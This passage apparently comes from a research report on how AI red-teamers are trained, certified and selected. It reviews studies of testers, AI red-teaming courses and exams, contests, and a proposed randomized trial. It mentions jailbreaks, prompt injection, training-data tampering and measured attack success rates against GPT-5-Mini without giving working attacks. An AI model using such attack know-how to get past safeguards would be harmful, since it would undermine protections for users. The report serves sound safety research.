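*Do exploratory testers need formal training?* (Micallef, Porter and Borg, 2016) compared ten formally trained testers with ten untrained ones. According to a summary in *Discovering Boundary Values of Feature-based Machine Learning Classifiers through Exploratory Datamorphic Testing* (2021), the two groups tended to find different faults. Trained testers were better at finding input validation errors, where a program accepts data it should reject, such as letters in a phone number. Untrained testers mostly found errors in the content. The groups did equally well on faults in the program's logic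 and in how its interface worked.

The researchers didn't decide who got trained. *Testing the tester* (Borg, 2015), a dissertation that compared the same two kinds of tester on an online shop, describes the trained group as experienced as well as qualified. If the 2016 study recruited in the same way, its trained testers' advantage may have come from years of work. With only ten people in each group, a study can reliably detect only very large differences (about 1.3 standard deviations), so a finding that the groups did "equally well" doesn't rule out a useful benefit from training.

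Still, the pattern is plausible, because a course can easily teach a standard check, like typing letters into a number field, and people who have learned such checks will probably use them. If red-teaming courses work the same way, their graduates may find more of the failures the courses cover but no more of any others. Borg concluded that untrained testers can add value to a team, which fits the case for mixing people who notice different things.

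Şahin Gebizli and Sözer (2017), in *Impact of education and experience level on the effectiveness of exploratory testing*, studied 19 practitioners testing a digital television system. Experience significantly affected both the number of failures people found per hour and the number of critical failures they found. Education affected only the number found per hour.

"Education" here meant higher education rather than a course in testing, so the result is weak evidence on whether companies should train their testers. Şahin Gebizli and Sözer counted people as experienced if they had worked for at least two years. People who are bad at testing may leave before then, so the benefit of experience may partly reflect who stayed rather than what they learned through practice. Experience may also have helped because these testers knew televisions. Professionals had no significant advantage over students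 in Afzal and colleagues' test of an ordinary text editor.

### Students who reverse-engineered chips

Like red-teamers, people who reverse-engineer computer chips have to work out how an unfamiliar system behaves, usually without its designers' notes. *Promoting the Acquisition of Hardware Reverse Engineering Skills* (Wiesen, Becker and colleagues, 2021) describes one study with 20 students at a North American university and another with 18 at a German one. The students had six weeks of lectures and homework, then eight weeks of practical projects.

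For each project, students received a list of a chip design's logic gates (its basic building blocks) and the connections between them, without helpful names or comments. They started with a toy encryption chip of 131 gates. Next they analysed the control logic of a similar chip, and then a version in which that logic was disguised. The last project was a real encryption design with 2,176 gates, from which they had to extract the secret key.

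Students scored an average of 77% on the last project, which suggests that many of them had learned a difficult skill. But the researchers gave no comparable test before the course and had no comparison group, so they can't show how much the teaching contributed. They also left out five people who hadn't completed all the tasks and may have learned the least.

Wiesen and colleagues conclude that students solved harder tasks "in successively shorter time intervals", but their results contradict this. Students took longer on the last project than on the first, and their scores fell. They did analyse the disguised control logic faster than the undisguised version, which may be a sign of growing fluency. But the undisguised version was the first project in which they had to automate their work, so they probably spent part of that time learning how to do so.

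The students also took an intelligence test. Those with better working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) scored higher on the last project, with a correlation of 0.72. The correlation was 0.69 for processing speed but only 0.18 for overall IQ. Wiesen and colleagues suggest that working memory helped because the last project required methods from the earlier ones.

These numbers call for a lot of caution. The researchers report 72 correlations, seven of them significant, but three or four would probably look significant by chance. Their table also marks a correlation of 0.41 with solution time as significant but not one of 0.88, though both should come from the same 20 students. Even if working memory matters, people with less of it may still be able to learn. Wiesen and colleagues suggest building reminders of earlier material into the assignments, and a red-teamer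 can make the work easier by keeping a log.

### Learning with AI help

AI tools let beginners attempt security tasks that they couldn't do alone, which makes it harder to tell what they have learned. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a single novice, who was one of the two authors, for almost a year. She was a computer science student who had worked in IT for about six years but had no hacking experience. She used an AI system that plans attacks and runs hacking tools.

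After some practice challenges, she attempted five from an Austrian cybersecurity contest and solved four. The researchers compared her with 29 people who had tried the contest's challenges and answered a survey, although only some of them reported on each challenge. She was slower than their average on three challenges and faster on two, and she tried more strategies than average on all five.

She reported that she could now do beginner-level tasks on her own, but nobody tested her without the AI. The study shows that one technically experienced novice could make substantial progress with an AI tool, but it doesn't show that the tool taught her to hack. Her system ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A novice using one of today's models could probably solve more challenges while learning less. Schachner and Wachter cite a study in which people who used AI for an unfamiliar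 programming task learned less and weren't significantly faster.

How beginners use an AI agent may affect how well they do. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes novices who kept handing tasks to an agent, hoping for an answer. This worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novices overall. Other beginners asked the AI for information and used what they learned to give it better tasks. The second approach seems better, but people may also resort to the first because they are already stuck on something hard.

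### What courses and certificates test

Several companies now sell training and certificates in AI red-teaming. OffSec (2026), a security training company, offers an 11-module course for people who already work in security or AI. It covers attacks on AI agents, on the documents and databases that models draw on, and on the cloud systems that run the models. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming and AI Security Masterclass + AIRTP+ Certification* requires less background and covers jailbreaks, prompt injection, defences, automated attacks, and the problems with attack success rate. Hack The Box's *Be the human element in AI hacking with HTB COAE* (2026) announces an exam based on a curriculum that the company developed with Google. That curriculum also covers tampering with a model's training data.

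| Certificate | Preparation | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| OSAI (OffSec) | 11 modules | 24 hours to attack a simulated company network, then 24 hours to submit a report |
| AIRTP+ (Learn Prompting) | About 25 hours, including three practical projects | 40 questions and two live challenges within 24 hours, with notes allowed |
| COAE (Hack The Box) | 12 modules | A seven-day attack on a simulated company |

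All three exams make candidates attack something, which is a much better test of skill than a quiz alone. The OSAI exam also requires some knowledge of AI. Its scoring rules imply that five of the eight targets have AI weaknesses and are together worth 75 of the 100 points. The pass mark is 75, so a skilled network hacker who can't exploit any of those weaknesses would get at most 25 points and fail.

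OffSec strongly encourages candidates to use AI throughout the exam. This is realistic, since a working red-teamer would use it too, but it makes a pass harder to interpret. An employer would need to know how many points an AI agent could score with hardly any human help. To add realism, OffSec also includes two machines that have no planted weakness and earn no points. An examiner could use such machines to count how often candidates report weaknesses that aren't there.

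Finding a hidden answer on a machine tests whether someone can provoke a known kind of failure, and writing the report tests whether they can document it. Neither tests whether they would notice a failure nobody had planned for. OffSec requires reports detailed enough that a reader can repeat the attack by copying and pasting. That detail is useful, but a report on an attack against a language model should also state how often the attack works.

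The three companies' course pages give no pass rates and no evidence that graduates find more failures than people who didn't take the course. Learn Prompting quotes praise from past students. It also cites *The Attacker Moves Second* and says its course teaches the same approach, but that study compared people with an automated search, not trained people with untrained ones. OffSec's older certificate, the OSCP, was a poor predictor of results in the live penetration-testing trial.

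There are cheaper ways to start. Microsoft has a video series called AI Red Teaming 101, and the practice challenges that Minnich, Lopez and Pouliot designed for a 2024 course are open to anyone in *AI Red Teaming Playground Labs*. Tech Policy Press' *Red Teaming Generative AI in Classrooms and Beyond* describes a workshop in which participants role-played conversations with a "virtual therapist" and a history tutor, and thought through what could go wrong with each.

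*DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) outlines a half-day tutorial for 30 to 50 people. After 90 minutes of teaching, participants red-team a chatbot in pairs, first with no restrictions and then looking for a specific risk. They then work in larger groups. After each round, everyone discusses what worked. The schedule alternates about 15 minutes of attacking with 15 minutes away from it, partly to reduce fatigue. The organisers were pleased with how engaged people were at two earlier events, but the outline includes no measure of what participants learned.

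### Selecting people or training them

Companies can also recruit people who are already good at red-teaming. Gray Swan (2025) reported that it had hired more than ten contractors and several full-time employees from among its contest participants. In a challenge it ran with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan offered fast-tracked job interviews at both organisations to the top ten finishers.

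A contest is a sensible hiring test because it resembles the job. But its ranking may not separate the best from the very good. In the challenge with the institute, the top five each had 924 distinct successes, probably because they had broken everything that counted, so they were ranked by speed.

Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* describes weekly challenges that are meant to build skills as well as display them. Participants get ten points for every success, rewards for taking part week after week, and a "skill label" for each type of failure they attempt. A high score may therefore reflect talent, practice, or a lot of free time. The hiring figures don't show whether the contests made people better at red-teaming or identified people who were already good at it.

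Selection can be surprisingly powerful, even with an imperfect test. If scores follow a bell curve and a company hires the top 20% of applicants, their average score on the test is 1.4 standard deviations above that of all applicants. Their advantage on the job will be smaller:

expected advantage = 1.4 × correlation between test and later performance

Nobody has published the correlation between AI red-teamers' performance on one system and their performance on another. For Nielsen and Landauer's usability inspectors, the correlation between two interfaces was 0.57. If red-teamers were equally consistent, a company that hired the top fifth of its applicants based on a trial would get people about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and a course would have to be very good to match that. If the company had to hire half of its applicants, the advantage would drop to about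 0.45.

Training is therefore most useful when there are few people to choose from. If thousands of people enter jailbreaking contests, a company can select the best of them as general attackers. If it needs doctors who speak Khmer, it will have far fewer candidates and might do better to teach the ones it can find. A jailbreaking contest would also be a poor way to choose these doctors, because they are useful mainly for recognising bad advice.

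Red-teamers could also learn through apprenticeship. Wiesen and colleagues note that most people who reverse-engineer chips learned on the job or as a hobby. No study cited here compared apprentices with people who had taken a course, but working beside an expert could help red-teamers understand why an attack failed. A refusal gives them little information about what went wrong, whereas an experienced colleague may see that they changed five things at once or kept rewording an idea that was never going to work. The security engineer at DEF CON who kept submitting single jailbreaks started winning prizes after several discussions with the judges.

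Such feedback takes up a lot of experts' time. In Nangia and colleagues' trial, evaluating one worker's questions in one round took an average of 30 minutes. Learn Prompting needs less of their time because students record each prompt, the model's response and what they changed next, then compare their approach with a recorded solution. This could work well for attacks that failed, but it can't help with model failures that a student saw and didn't recognise. Planted failures would solve that problem. After a practice session, a teacher could show a student the chatbot's £50 refund that the student had accepted as correct, and ask what should have made them suspicious.

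### Tricks and habits

Even effective training for red-teamers may not stay useful for long. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports an experiment in which 127 paid red-teamers attacked GPT-5-Mini and a version retrained to prioritize instructions from more trusted sources. The red-teamers could keep refining their attacks.

| Target | Tasks on which attackers succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success rate per attempt |
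|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| The retrained version | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |

The retrained model was harder to break even though people tried more often. The experiment shows how much one round of retraining can lower the success rates of people whose ability hasn't changed. It doesn't show that skills decay, because the researchers didn't train anyone or follow people over time. A trained red-teamer who tests newer models every year could get steadily worse results without having forgotten anything.

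Courses that teach specific attacks need frequent updates. One of Learn Prompting's three projects uses challenges from the original HackAPrompt contest, which its organisers wrote up in 2023. Those challenges may still be good exercises for beginners, but beating them is weak evidence that someone can break a current model. Learn Prompting's certificate is valid for two years. OffSec awards two credentials for the same exam. The OSAI never expires, while the OSAI+ lapses after three years unless the holder completes further training.

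Some habits should stay useful longer than specific tricks because they don't depend on a particular model. These are keeping a log, testing a guess about why an attack failed, repeating a success in fresh chats, and asking who could be harmed. Inie and colleagues found that broad strategies outlast specific techniques, which supports this, but there appears to be no study in which one group learned habits, another learned tricks, and both were then tested on newer models. Teaching only habits might fail, since a beginner who knows no attacks has little to log. A sensible course would probably use current tricks as worked examples and have students explain which part of each one might still work on other models.

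### A trial that would separate the claims

A trial with three groups could test all four claims:

1. Recruit 240 people who haven't worked as red-teamers and have each of them test a chatbot with planted failures.
2. Randomly assign 80 people to a 20-hour course that combines instruction, practice and feedback. Another 80 spend 20 hours practising on the same chatbots without instruction, and the last 80 get no training.
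3. Give everyone two further tests, one on a chatbot that the trained groups practised on and one on a product nobody has seen, built on a different model.
4. Have graders who don't know anyone's group check the reports.
5. Three months later, test everyone again on another unfamiliar product, built on a newer model.

Comparing the practice-only group with the untrained group would show what practice does, and comparing the course group with the practice-only group would show what instruction adds. If course graduates did better on the familiar chatbot but not on the unseen product, they would have learned about that chatbot rather than about red-teaming. All three groups would take the final test at the same time, so a harder model would lower everyone's score without making the comparison unfair.

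The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference worth detecting:

people per group ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For half a standard deviation, the formula gives 63 people per group, and a small correction for estimating the spread from the data raises this to 64. If people find 10 of 20 planted failures on average, with a standard deviation of 4, half a standard deviation is two failures. Detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would take almost 400 people per group.

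If each group starts with 80 people and a fifth drop out, 64 remain. The organisers should still try to retest the dropouts, because otherwise a course that drives away its weakest students would look better than it is.

The people who write the course shouldn't know which failures the organisers will plant, or they may teach students to look for those. Everyone should get the same time, number of attempts and AI tools during each test. Some copies of each product should contain no planted failures. Participants should use the same report form, since graders might otherwise recognise the style taught in the course. The organisers could score any real failures separately.

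Other researchers have tried parts of this design. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Gamified Exploratory GUI Testing*, 144 people tested web applications with or without game features, which included planted bugs. In *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), programming students were briefly taught to write prompts that would help someone learn, and about six weeks later they took a test on a topic their course hadn't covered. The test had only one question, so it would have been a noisy measure of any one student's skill. A red-teaming trial should therefore use several products or longer sessions.

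The trial would give 160 people 20 hours of training each and all 240 participants four two-hour tests. This would take about 5,100 hours of participants' time, slightly more than the estimated 4,720 hours that people spent on Anthropic's first classifier bounty.

The trial could also help companies decide whether to train red-teamers or select for skill when hiring. Comparing the untrained group's first and later scores would show how well a two-hour test predicts performance on a different product three months later. If the correlation were 0.5, applicants in the top fifth on the test would later score an average of about 0.7 standard deviations above the whole applicant pool, which a company could compare with the gain from the course.
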